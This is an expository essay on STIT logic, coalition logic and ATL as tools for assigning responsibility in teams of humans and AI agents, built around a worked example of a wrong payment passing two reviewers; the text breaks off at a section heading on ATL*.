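# Formal agency logics for assigning responsibility within teams of humans and AI agents

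## The question and a worked example

Formal agency logics are artificial languages for stating what an agent or group of agents brings about, and what it could have brought about instead. The oldest, STIT logic, comes from philosophy and takes its name from the phrase "seeing to it that". Coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) come from game theory and computer science, and their typical formula means that a group can force a result whatever everyone else does. Since the early 2010s, researchers who study multi-agent systems (several programs, robots or people acting in one environment) have used these languages to define responsibility. They ask who, among many agents, could have prevented a harmful outcome.

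The question becomes practical when AI agents spend money. The designers of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed common standard for purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf, ask who is accountable when an incorrect transaction goes through. They consider the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the issuer, the payment service provider and the orchestration layer, which is the software that coordinates the rest. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a review of the field by the law firm Fenwick, says US federal and state laws give no clear answer either.

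Given a description of who could do what, a logic can determine who was in a position to stop the harm. This is a narrower question than the legal one, which a logic will not settle. The description has to be precise enough to compute with, so it helps to use one small case throughout.

### One payment, three agents

A drafting agent, D, prepares a payment, which is either correct or wrong. A checking agent, C, and a human, H, each pass it or block it. The payment goes out unless both block it. The harm is that a wrong payment goes out. In the actual run, D prepares a wrong payment, C and H both pass it, and it goes out.

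Each of the three has two options, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or joint actions.

| D writes | C | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | pass | pass | wrong payment goes out: harm (the actual run) |
| wrong | pass | block | wrong payment goes out: harm |
| wrong | block | pass | wrong payment goes out: harm |
| wrong | block | block | nothing goes out |
| correct | pass | pass | correct payment goes out |
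| correct | pass | block | correct payment goes out |
| correct | block | pass | correct payment goes out |
| correct | block | block | nothing goes out |

Three of the eight are harmful. In the last row, the reviewers stop a good payment, which is a nuisance but not the harm in question. A firm that also cared about stopping good payments would have to name that as a second harm and run the analysis again.

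The release rule looks careless. If the firm instead sent a payment only when both reviewers passed it, just one of the eight joint actions would be harmful, and either C or H alone could stop a wrong payment. Under the lax rule, neither can. The case is worth studying because each reviewer can then truthfully say that, with the other one passing the payment, a block would have changed nothing.

### Writing the example down

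The standard model for such a situation is a concurrent game structure. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, use it for systems whose parts make separate choices: in each step every player chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. Notations vary. The one that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, use for their verification software fits the payment with the least fuss. It is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

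G = ⟨Ag, AP, S, s₀, {Actₐ}, δ, λ⟩

- Ag is the set of agents, here D, C and H.
- AP is the set of atoms, the basic statements that are true or false in a state. One is enough: *harm*, "a wrong payment has gone out".
- S is the set of states. There are four: s₀, before anyone has acted; s₁, a correct payment has gone out; s₂, nothing has gone out; s₃, a wrong payment has gone out.
- s₀ is the state in which everything starts.
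- Actₐ is the set of actions of agent a: {correct, wrong} for D, and {pass, block} for C and for H.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state. The table above is δ at s₀, so that, for instance, δ(s₀, (wrong, pass, block)) = s₃.
- λ is the labelling function, which lists the atoms true in each state. It puts *harm* at s₃ and nowhere else.

Strictly, δ must also be defined at s₁, s₂ and s₃, where no agent has anything left to do. In this version every agent has the same actions in every state, so the simplest fix is to have every joint action there leave the state unchanged. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) includes an extra function that specifies the actions available to each agent in each state, which would allow a single idle action once the payment is settled, without changing any verdict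 of responsibility.

In these definitions, a run is a sequence of states. All three harmful joint actions produce the same sequence, s₀, s₃, so it doesn't show whether C passed or blocked. Assigning responsibility also requires a record of the actions, so "the actual run" here always means that the agents played (wrong, pass, pass) at s₀ and reached s₃.

A coalition is any set of agents, from a single agent to the whole team. Its members need not have agreed on anything, or be able to. C and H are a coalition even if they have never exchanged a message. Some accounts of group responsibility assume more. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) describes one, which Bulling and Dastani proposed in 2013, in which the members can communicate and form a joint intention. The tuple does not include this assumption about the agents.

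A strategy specifies an agent's action in every situation it may meet. Formally, it is a function from histories (the finite sequences of states so far) to actions. In the payment example, each agent acts once, so a strategy is a single action. Each agent has two strategies, and C and H as a pair have four. When a coalition's strategy is fixed, the other agents can still act freely. If C and H both block, the result is always s₂, but if both pass, it is s₁ or s₃, depending on D.

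Alur and colleagues describe the power to force a result as a contest. A protagonist picks the coalition's moves, then an antagonist picks everybody else's. The coalition can force the result if the protagonist has a way to win whatever the antagonist picks. This is a worst-case test, so what D and C can force depends on every action available to H, even though H presumably does not want wrong payments to go out.

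Because the example has one step, the actual run reveals each agent's whole strategy. In a longer run, the log shows only what an agent did in the situations that arose, and many different strategies may fit the same log. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) builds this difficulty into its definitions. The difficulty becomes more serious when the agent is a learned policy, meaning the behaviour of a trained model.

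All three agents choose at once unless otherwise stated. Taken literally, this means that C and H choose before seeing the draft they are supposed to check. In the alternative model, D moves first and the reviewers respond. The difference matters because what agents see before choosing can change what a coalition can force, even when the possible sequences of states stay the same. Alur and colleagues show this with two systems that allow exactly the same sequences of states. In both, a process sets a variable x and an environment sets a variable y. If the environment must choose y independently, it cannot ensure that the two stay equal. If it can respond to the new value of x within the same step, it can keep them equal for ever.

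In the payment case, C and H can rule out the harm whether or not they have read the draft. Without reading it, they can do so only by blocking every payment, including the correct ones, whereas after reading it they can block just the wrong ones. They could have prevented the harm in both situations, but the claim that they ought to have done so is far more persuasive if they had read the draft.

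### Making it happen and letting it happen

An agent or group bears active responsibility for a harm if its actual choice made the harm unavoidable. It bears passive responsibility if the harm occurred and it could have prevented it. De Giacomo and colleagues describe the difference as making something happen versus letting it happen.

D wrote the wrong payment, but that alone did not make the harm unavoidable, since C and H could still have prevented it by both blocking. D and C together did make it unavoidable, because after a wrong payment and one pass, H's choice no longer matters. The same is true of D and H. So these two pairs (and, trivially, the whole team) are actively responsible, but no single agent is. Passive responsibility is easier to incur. D could have prevented the harm by writing a correct payment, so D is passively responsible.

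It is also weaker, as an example from De Giacomo and colleagues shows. A robot looks after a plant and decides in the morning and in the afternoon whether to water it. Rain may also water the plant. The robot never waters it, no rain falls, and the plant dies. The robot did not force its death, because rain could still have saved it. But given that no rain came, watering would have prevented the death, so the robot is responsible at least in that minimal sense.

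The meaning of "could have prevented" depends on assumptions about the other agents. Under the but-for test, an agent could have prevented the harm if acting differently would have avoided it while the others acted as they did. Under the strategic test, an agent or coalition could have prevented the harm if it had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever the others did.

The literature calls both conditions passive responsibility, which can mislead readers. The basic definition in De Giacomo and colleagues holds the environment's strategy fixed, which in a one-step case amounts to the but-for test. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the strategic test and adds the condition that no smaller group would have sufficed. In the actual run, the two tests give the same result for each agent, and also for each group if the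 but-for test lets all members of a group act differently at once. They differ in the run where D writes a wrong payment, C passes it and H blocks it. Given H's block, a block from C would have stopped the payment, so C meets the but-for test. But C fails the strategic test, because C had no strategy that avoids the harm whatever D and H do.

### Before the act and after it

Responsibility can also be something an agent foresees or something an investigator assigns. De Giacomo and colleagues call these anticipation and attribution, while other writers use *ex ante* and *ex post*. Anticipation concerns the responsibility an agent could incur by making a certain choice, so it has to account for everything the others might do. Attribution happens once everyone has chosen and the result is known.

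The same agent can fare differently on the two. Before anyone has acted, C may still turn out to be responsible under the but-for test if it passes the payment. D may write a wrong payment and H may block it, so that the money leaves only because C passed it. If C blocks, it cannot be responsible, because a wrong payment would then go out only if H passed it, and a pass from C would not have stopped it. So by passing, C risks a responsibility that it could be sure of avoiding by blocking.

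In the actual run, H passes as well, and the but-for test clears C because a block from C would no longer have made any difference. C took the riskier course and escapes responsibility because H took it too. This uncomfortable result is one reason why people who write rules for reviewers may care more about anticipation than about attribution. Dastani and Yazdanpanah also see a use for the forward-looking notion in planning, where a coordinator could make two people responsible for supplying a hospital with masks if together they can avoid any shortage. Most verdicts below are backward-looking, since they concern a payment that has already gone out.

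### What "responsibility" means here, and what it leaves open

In ordinary speech, "responsibility" covers more than causes and strategies. Following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. An actor may be a cause of an event, hold a role with tasks or duties, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. Agency logics deal with the causal sense and with the strategic question of what an agent or group had the power to prevent. The other three senses raise separate questions: whether H had a duty to check the account number, whether H's employer must refund the customer, and whether H deserves blame.

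Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. On their account, an outcome is morally attributable to someone who caused it, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be blamed, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Negligence, the main route to civil liability in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, a harm that the breach caused, and a harm of the kind the duty was meant to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but are not to blame for it. D might be in a similar position if the invoice it worked from was a good forgery.

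Even the claim of necessity is open to question. Under vicarious liability, which Porter and colleagues themselves describe, an employer can have to pay for an employee's wrong without having caused the harm. Philosophers also dispute whether blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that it does, and their three conditions are an autonomous choice, a causal contribution and a reasonable opportunity to act differently. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample, a man named Jones does something for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in, and Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Anyone persuaded by this example will doubt that failing a could-have-prevented test always excuses an agent.

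Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be legally or morally responsible. They note that no legal system treats AI systems as persons, and they argue that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. If they are right, a moral or legal inquiry that finds D could have prevented the harm must go on to examine the people and firms that built and deployed D. There is also a risk of blaming H alone, as the only human in the model. The literature calls someone in H's position a moral crumple zone, because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system. Porter and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

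Whoever set up the model chose to leave out the people who built D. Braham and van Hees point out that the choice of game determines whose conduct can be judged. In their example, a neighbour promises to water a plant and doesn't. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and she escapes judgement only because the game doesn't include her as a player. The most obvious omission from the payment example is the manager who chose the lax release rule. If we add this manager, M, as a fourth agent who picks either the lax rule or the strict one, M alone could not have guaranteed safety, because a wrong payment that both reviewers pass goes out under either rule. But M and C together could have, if M chose the strict rule and C blocked the payment, and so could M and H in the same way. Adding M therefore increases the number of coalitions that could have prevented the harm, although D, C and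 H did exactly what they did before.

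## STIT logic: what an agent or group sees to

STIT logic states exactly what each agent did, using an operator read "agent i sees to it that φ", where φ is any sentence, such as "a wrong payment goes out". The operator applies to a whole sentence, as "necessarily" and "possibly" do, which makes STIT a modal logic.

In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991), Belnap traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so. Modern logicians returned to it through law and ethics because they wanted to express what someone ought to see to. Belnap credits Brian Chellas's 1969 work with the first explicit semantics, the rules for when such a sentence is true. The dominant approach in philosophy, which owes most to Donald Davidson, instead treats actions as events. Belnap objects that events, unlike sentences, have no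 negations. The sentence "C stops the payment" can follow "C did not see to it that", "C could have seen to it that" or "C ought to have seen to it that". An inquiry into a reviewer who let something through consists largely of such sentences.

*Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) sets out the standard theory of STIT logic. Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed the theory from 1988 onwards and published their book on it in 2001. John Horty extended it to groups and strategies the same year.

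### Moments, histories and choice cells

STIT models are trees of moments, where m < m′ means that m comes before m′. A moment can have many possible futures but only one past. A history is a maximal chain of moments, that is, one complete way for the world to go. The histories that run through a moment m are the possibilities still open at m. Sentences are true or false at a moment and a history together, written m/h, because m alone may leave open whether the payment goes out.

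Each agent's choice cells partition the histories through m, so every history belongs to exactly one of that agent's cells. The agent acts at m by selecting a cell, which narrows down the possible histories. The other agents and chance determine which history within that cell comes about.

The payment example needs one moment of choice, m, and eight histories through it, numbered in the order of the earlier table:

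- h₁: D writes a wrong payment, C and H both pass it (the actual history)
- h₂: wrong, C passes, H blocks
- h₃: wrong, C blocks, H passes
- h₄: wrong, both block
- h₅ to h₈: the same four combinations with a correct payment

D's two cells are {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄} for "wrong" and {h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈} for "correct". C's are {h₁, h₂, h₅, h₆} for "pass" and {h₃, h₄, h₇, h₈} for "block". H's are {h₁, h₃, h₅, h₇} for "pass" and {h₂, h₄, h₆, h₈} for "block".

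The theory puts two conditions on the cells. The first, no choice between undivided histories, prevents an agent from separating two histories at m if they stay together until some later moment. In the concurrent game structure, the sequence of states did not show who had passed and who had blocked. In a STIT tree, this condition means that h₁ and h₂ cannot share their next moment, because H's choice at m separates them. The tree therefore has three different later moments at which a wrong payment has gone out, and the history shows what each agent did.

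The other condition, independence of agents, is much stronger. It requires every combination of available cells, one from each agent, to share at least one history. Here each of the 2 × 2 × 2 combinations contains exactly one history, so the condition holds. It would fail if, say, H's screen offered the "block" button only when C had blocked. The combination "C passes, H blocks" would then be impossible, and h₂ and h₆ would disappear. A model of such a screen must have C choose at an earlier moment, after which H has either one option or two.

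Some uses of STIT do not need the tree of moments. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) studies obligation without time, so it keeps only single moments and their division into choices. It still treats independence of agents as a central principle.

### The Chellas and deliberative operators

Let *harm* be true at m/h if a wrong payment goes out on h as a result of the choices at m. For a group I (which may have a single member), the main operators have these truth conditions:

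- □φ, "φ is settled", is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history through m.
- ◇φ, "φ is still possible", is true at m/h if φ is true at m on at least one history through m.
- [I cstit]φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history in the cell that I selects at m/h.
- [I dstit]φ is true at m/h if [I cstit]φ is true there and □φ is false.

The "c" stands for Chellas, whose 1969 operator was similar, and the "d" stands for deliberative. Both operators require that the agent's choice guarantee φ whatever everyone else does.

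The deliberative operator adds the negative condition that φ must fail on some history through the moment. Horty and Belnap examined this condition in *The deliberative stit* (1995). Without it, agents get credit for anything that was going to be true anyway. Suppose the supplier's invoice arrived yesterday. This is true on all eight histories, so D, C and H each see to it that the invoice arrived yesterday under the Chellas operator, but none of them does under the deliberative operator.

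The negative condition also implies that the agent had an alternative. If [I dstit]φ is true, φ fails on some history in a cell that I did not select, so I had a different choice under which φ might not have come about. But an agent can deliberatively see to a harm even if none of its choices would have ruled that harm out, as in a payment case below.

Logicians usually take the Chellas operator as basic because it is easier to work with, and each operator can be defined in terms of the other. Both operators give the same result for *harm* in the payment example, because *harm* is false on h₄ to h₈ and so is not settled.

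Independence limits what one agent can see to. If i sees to it that φ, no other agent j could have seen to it at that moment that φ is false. And i cannot see to it that j sees to φ unless φ is already settled. Canavotto concludes that standard STIT has no interesting way to represent one agent making another do something at the same moment. A model of an orchestrator giving D an instruction that D cannot refuse must therefore place the instruction at an earlier moment, where it narrows D's later options.

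### Groups

A group's choice is the intersection of its members' choices. When D writes a wrong payment and C passes it, the pair selects the histories in both agents' choices: {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄} ∩ {h₁, h₂, h₅, h₆} = {h₁, h₂}. This definition makes group STIT undecidable with three or more agents.

The table gives the results on the actual history h₁. Its last column concerns ability, which comes next.

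| Coalition | Histories left open by its choice | Sees to the harm? | Could have seen to it that there was no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | no | yes |
| C | h₁, h₂, h₅, h₆ | no | no |
| H | h₁, h₃, h₅, h₇ | no | no |
| D, C | h₁, h₂ | yes | yes |
| D, H | h₁, h₃ | yes | yes |
| C, H | h₁, h₅ | no | yes |
| D, C, H | h₁ | yes | yes |

The third column matches the earlier verdicts on active responsibility, which now have exact truth conditions. C and H together do not see to the harm because D might have written a correct payment, as on h₅.

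The whole team qualifies only because it contains a pair that does. Adding members can only shrink the set of open histories, so if a group sees to something, every group that contains it does too. If two agents in a firm of a hundred caused the harm, every group that includes those two would count as seeing to it.

### Could have seen to it that not

To write that a group could have seen to it that the harm did not occur, one puts the possibility operator in front:

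◇[I cstit]¬*harm*

This is true if at least one of I's cells contains only harmless histories. D has such a cell, "correct". C has none, because its "block" cell contains h₃. C and H together have the cell {h₄, h₈}. The order of the operators matters. [I cstit]¬*harm* describes what the group is doing, and it is false of every coalition on h₁. With ◇ in front, the formula describes an option, and it has the same truth value on all eight histories because the options at m do not depend on what anyone chooses.

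Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, write "could have prevented" differently. Let Ag \ I be everyone outside I. Their formula is:

*harm* ∧ ¬[Ag \ I cstit]*harm*

The harm occurred, but the others' actual choices alone did not guarantee it. So some history compatible with those choices is harmless, and coalition I could have brought it about by choosing otherwise. For single agents this is the but-for test, whereas ◇[I cstit]¬*harm* is the strategic test. As before, the two tests agree about every coalition on h₁ but disagree about C on h₂, where D's and H's choices leave h₄ open.

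The but-for formula also connects active and passive responsibility. On h₁, C could not have prevented the harm because D and H saw to it without C, and in the model these are the same fact. Excusing C on this ground therefore also implicates D and H, and excusing H implicates D and C.

### More than one moment

So far, all the agents have chosen at the same time, but in a real workflow the draft comes before the other steps. The Chellas operator covers only the choices made at a single moment and allows no delay between a choice and its effect.

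Suppose D chooses at m₀, and a wrong draft leads to a later moment m₁, where C and H choose. The harm now lies in the future, so we need a temporal operator such as F, "at some later moment". The related operator X means "at the next moment" and requires time to move in steps. [I cstit]F*harm* means that the present choice of I guarantees that the harm will occur.

At m₀ no group, not even the whole team, sees to the future harm, because the reviewers have nothing to choose yet and D's wrong draft leaves h₁ to h₄ open, of which h₄ is harmless. At m₁ only h₁ to h₄ remain, and C's pass narrows them to h₁ and h₂, which are both harmful. C and H each individually see to the harm, also under the deliberative operator. But C could not have prevented it, because H's pass was also enough to guarantee it.

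The agents performed the same actions as before, but the result is now two guilty individuals instead of two guilty pairs, and D is no longer among the guilty. This is defensible, since a single pass releases a wrong draft once it exists, but it is an incomplete account of the whole episode. To describe what D and C did together, the logic has to combine choices made at different moments.

Horty's strategic STIT lets it do so. A strategy selects a cell at each moment the agent may reach. If D's strategy is to write a wrong payment and C's is to pass whatever arrives, only h₁ and h₂ are compatible with both, so at m₀ the pair had a joint strategy that guaranteed the harm. Canavotto describes the key operator of strategic STIT as a fused operator of long-term ability, which combines "possibly" and "sees to it". It therefore expresses that a group has a strategy, but not which strategy the group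 was following.

Work on temporal STIT logic continues, much of it aimed at legal applications. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine discrete time steps with operators for obligation. Their language can express duties that persist over time and legal powers as the jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined them. It would suit, for example, a reviewer's standing duty to check payments.

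### Names for actions

Basic STIT also has no names for actions. The cell {h₁, h₂, h₅, h₆} represents C passing this particular payment, but nothing in the model marks it as the same kind of action as C passing yesterday's payment or H passing this one. An auditor who wants to state that C passes every payment from a certain supplier needs a name for that kind of action.

Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in STIT Semantics*, add terms for action types, which are repeatable kinds of action, and treat each cell in an agent's choice partition as an instance of a type. Their main purpose was to express what an agent can knowingly bring about, but *Doing without action types* (2021) shows that a standard version of STIT with knowledge can reproduce such analyses without types. Types are still useful for stating that one kind of action interferes with another, which is how Alexandru Baltag,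 Ilaria Canavotto and Sonja Smets use them.

### Causing without guaranteeing

Baltag, Canavotto and Smets start from a case that standard STIT gets wrong. Alice shoots Dan dead. Beth, a bystander, could have spoiled the shot by hitting Alice's arm, but she freezes. Because Beth could have intervened, Alice's choice did not guarantee the death, so standard STIT concludes that Alice did not see to it that Dan died, even though she caused his death. D is in Alice's position, since the reviewers could have stopped the wrong payment but did not.

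The refinement, which Canavotto presents in full, labels each agent's choice with an action type and specifies which types oppose which. For example, hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting. No action opposes itself, and whatever opposes an action also opposes any group action that includes it. At a given moment, an action has φ as its expected result if φ comes about next on every history through that moment in which the agent performs the action and nobody opposes it. Dan's death is the expected result of Alice's shooting but not of Beth's standing still, because on some histories Beth stands still and Alice never fires.

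Three notions of causal responsibility follow. All of them require that φ occurred, that it was not settled in advance, and that the agent or group performed an action with φ as its expected result.

- Potential responsibility requires nothing more.
- Strong responsibility also requires that the action pass the but-for test and that the agent or group had another action available.
- Plain responsibility replaces the but-for test with the NESS test (the action was a necessary element of some set of actual actions sufficient for φ), and again requires an available alternative.

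In a longer version of the case, Carl fires at Dan too, but Diana runs between them and Carl's bullet hits her. Dan dies from Alice's shot.

| Agent | Sees to the death (deliberative) | Potential | Strong | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Beth | no | no | no | no |
| Carl | no | yes | no | no |
| Diana | no | no | no | no |

Carl did something that would normally have killed Dan, but it did not contribute to his death. Canavotto compares this to attempted murder. If two shots both hit and each alone would have killed, each shooter has plain responsibility but neither has strong responsibility.

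Beth's row is the contentious one. Her standing still passes both the but-for test and the NESS test, since Dan would have lived if she had moved. She avoids responsibility only because death is not the expected result of standing still. Canavotto defends this by noting that English and American criminal law generally does not hold a mere bystander liable for failing to act, although it might hold a police officer on duty liable. C and H are closer to the police officer, because checking payments is their job.

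To apply the refinement to the payment, with everyone choosing at once, someone must decide which actions oppose which others. Suppose that the two reviewers' blocks together oppose D's writing a wrong payment, and that nothing else opposes anything. Then the harm is the expected result of D's action, and D alone is potentially, strongly and plainly responsible. Neither reviewer is responsible in any of the three senses, because passing a payment does not normally release a wrong one. The pairs {D, C} and {D, H} are potentially and plainly responsible but not strongly responsible, since the harm would have occurred even if the reviewer in the pair had blocked. The whole team is only potentially responsible, so the refinement removes some of the superfluous members that basic STIT allows.

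These verdicts on D depend on which oppositions the modeller stipulates. If the modeller lists none, h₄ counts against D, the harm is no longer the expected result of writing a wrong payment, and D no longer qualifies in any of the three senses. Canavotto accepts that people may disagree about what opposes what, and considers it a merit that the framework makes such disagreements explicit. That is fair for shootings, where common sense is a good guide, but in a dispute between the firm that built D and the firm that employs H, the two sides would first fight over the list of oppositions.

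The order of events causes more trouble. Canavotto considers a version in which Alice is already certain to shoot and Beth can still prevent the death. The definitions then make Beth causally responsible but not Alice, who has no alternative left. Canavotto replies that one would have to look at how Alice got into that position, and leaves the extension to sequences of actions for future work. The payment case has the same structure when D moves first. At m₁, C and H are each plainly responsible, but D is responsible at neither moment because later blocks do not count as opposition to the draft. Until someone supplies that extension, an investigator can find D responsible only by treating drafting and checking as simultaneous.

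## Coalition logic, ATL and strategy logic: what a group can force

STIT logic combines two operators, "possibly" and "sees to it", to express that a group could have prevented a harm. Coalition logic and ATL use a single operator for what a group can force, which makes their formulas short and easy to read, but they have no operator for what the group actually did. An inquiry into a harm needs both kinds of statement, and several extensions of ATL add a way to express the second.

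### Coalition logic

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, observed that simpler logics of action treat each agent in isolation. They can express that one agent can bring about one state and another agent a different state, but not what happens if both act at once. Pauly therefore attached a game to every state, in which each agent picks an action and the actions together determine the next state. Apart from notation, this is the concurrent game structure of the payment example.

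Coalition logic adds one operator to the usual "not" and "or". For a coalition A, the formula [A]φ is true at a state if A has some joint action such that, for every joint action of the agents outside A, φ is true in the next state. The formula [A]¬*harm* therefore expresses the strategic test for a single step, which is whether A can guarantee that *harm* is false in the next state.

The operator is based on effectivity. A coalition is effective for a set of states if it can guarantee that the next state belongs to the set. In the payment example, the possible next states are s₁ (a correct payment has gone out), s₂ (nothing has gone out) and s₃ (a wrong payment has gone out). The table lists the smallest sets for which each coalition is effective at s₀. Each coalition is also effective for any larger set that contains one of its listed sets.

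| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force |
|---|---|
| D | {s₁, s₂}, {s₂, s₃} |
| C alone, or H alone | {s₁, s₃} |
| D and C, or D and H | {s₁}, {s₃} |
| C and H | {s₂}, {s₁, s₃} |
| D, C and H | {s₁}, {s₂}, {s₃} |

The harmless states are s₁ and s₂, so a coalition can force a harmless outcome if one of its sets lies inside {s₁, s₂}. D can do this, as can C and H together, but neither reviewer can do it alone. The second row also shows that the lax release rule is lopsided, since C alone can guarantee that some payment goes out, by passing it, but cannot guarantee that none does.

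The operator has five axioms and a rule that lets logically equivalent formulas replace each other. Here ⊥ is a contradiction, ⊤ is a trivial truth, ∅ is the empty coalition and Ag is the whole team.

- ¬[A]⊥: no coalition can force a contradiction.
- [A]⊤: every coalition can force what is true anyway.
- [A](φ ∧ ψ) → [A]φ: a coalition that can force two things together can force the first.
- ¬[∅]¬φ → [Ag]φ: if φ is not ruled out, the whole team can bring it about.
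- ([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ) → [A ∪ B](φ ∧ ψ), provided A and B have no member in common.

Pauly proved that these axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all such games follows from them. The last axiom is superadditivity. If groups A and B share no members, and A has an action that guarantees φ while B has one that guarantees ψ, they can perform both actions at once and get both results. The groups can't overlap because a shared member might have to do two different things.

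Because of superadditivity, two coalitions with no member in common can never force contradictory results. Herzig and Lorini give the proof. If A can force φ and B can force ¬φ, then by superadditivity A and B together can force φ ∧ ¬φ, a contradiction, which the first axiom excludes. So once we know that D can force avoidance, we can conclude, without checking the eight joint actions again, that C and H cannot force the harm.

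Coalitions that overlap may each be able to force opposite outcomes. At s₀, D and C can together force the harm, and C and H can together force its avoidance. These abilities are consistent because C cannot both pass and block the same payment. An investigator who finds that one group could have caused a harm and another could have stopped it should therefore look for members the groups share, rather than assume the findings are inconsistent.

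Superadditivity sets a minimum for what a merged group can do, but no maximum. C and H can stop a payment together although neither can alone, and this cannot be deduced from their separate powers. If the firm released every payment whatever the reviewers did, neither C nor H could stop a wrong payment alone, just as now, but they could not stop one together either. Auditors who tested each safeguard separately would not be able to tell these two arrangements apart.

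The axioms also depend on assumptions about the game. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three: every coalition has some joint action available in every state, any two separate coalitions can combine their actions, and the actions of the whole team determine a unique next state. It constructs a complete logic that assumes none of them. Each assumption can fail in practice. For example, a crashed agent may have no action available, and a payment network may occasionally corrupt an account number, so that the same three choices lead to different results.

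*From Coalition Logic to STIT* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard 2006) points out that the usual repair for the last problem is to add chance as one more agent. This restores the axioms but makes some verdicts worse. The coalition operator requires a group to succeed whatever the outsiders do, and chance is now an outsider. If the network corrupts one payment in a million, D can no longer force avoidance, even by writing a correct payment. D's position is formally the same as if the network corrupted every second payment.

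### Handing power to someone else

Coalition operators can be nested. If the manager M first chooses between the lax and strict release rules, and D, C and H then act, the formula [M][C]¬*harm* is true at the start. It means that M can bring about a state in which C alone can avoid the harm. M does this by choosing the strict rule, under which C's block is enough. The same choice also gives H this power.

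The formula describes M as deciding how much power others will have, as managers and system designers often do. It does not mean that M can avoid the harm, because it leaves open whether C will use that power. It also differs from saying that M and C can avoid the harm by acting together, which describes a joint plan.

### ATL: next, always and until

Coalition logic looks one step ahead at a time. ATL adds goals that extend over a whole run. Its formulas are built from atoms with "not", "or" and three combinations of a coalition with a temporal operator:

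- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ: A has a strategy that guarantees φ in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ: A has a strategy that guarantees φ now and for ever after.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ): A has a strategy that guarantees that ψ eventually becomes true and that φ is true until then.

Coalition logic's [A]φ is the same as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ. "Eventually" is a special case of "until", with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ as shorthand for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(⊤ U φ).

Given a strategy for each member of A, the outcomes from a state q are the runs from q in which every member of A follows its own strategy while the other agents do anything they like. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ is true at q if the members of A have strategies such that φ is true at every position of every outcome. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, φ has to be true at the second position of every outcome, the one after q. For "until", every outcome must have a position where ψ is true, with φ true at all earlier positions.

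⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, for the empty coalition, means "whatever anyone does", and ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩, for the coalition of all agents, means "on at least one run". Older branching-time logics have only these two quantifiers, so they can express that the harm was inevitable or avoidable. Alur and colleagues also wanted to express who could avoid it.

In the payment example, s₀ satisfies ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬*harm* because D can write a correct payment. It also satisfies ⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩G¬*harm* because the two reviewers can prevent harm by both blocking. But it does not satisfy ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G¬*harm*, because each of C's two strategies can lead to harm, and it does not satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬*harm* for the same reason.

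These results hold at s₀ and can change as the run proceeds. Suppose D drafts first, and a wrong draft leads to a state t where C and H choose. D can no longer prevent the harm at t, so ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G¬*harm* is true at s₀ and false at t, whereas ⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩G¬*harm* is true at both. The claim "D could have prevented it" is therefore incomplete without a time.

ATL can also describe powers that must never lapse. One of Alur and colleagues' examples is a railway crossing, where the controller must be able to keep a train out whenever the train is outside the gate and has no permission to enter. A firm that handles many payments might likewise require

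⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*waiting* → ⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩X¬*harm*)

which means that, whatever happens, the reviewers can stop any payment that is waiting for them.

Everyday English is much less precise about coalitions. "The reviewers could have stopped the payment" may mean that each of them could have done so alone, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X¬*harm* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X¬*harm*, which is false at s₀, or that they could have done so together, ⟨⟨C, H⟩⟩X¬*harm*, which is true. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) includes this ambiguity in a set of 1,100 English requirements that experts translated into ATL and ATL\*, with both formulas given where a sentence allows both readings. The best small language model trained on the task translated 84% of the test sentences correctly, and the best commercial model, given a few examples, translated 86% correctly. With that many errors,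 someone who knows the logic still has to check the formula before anyone relies on the verdict.

### What ATL\* adds

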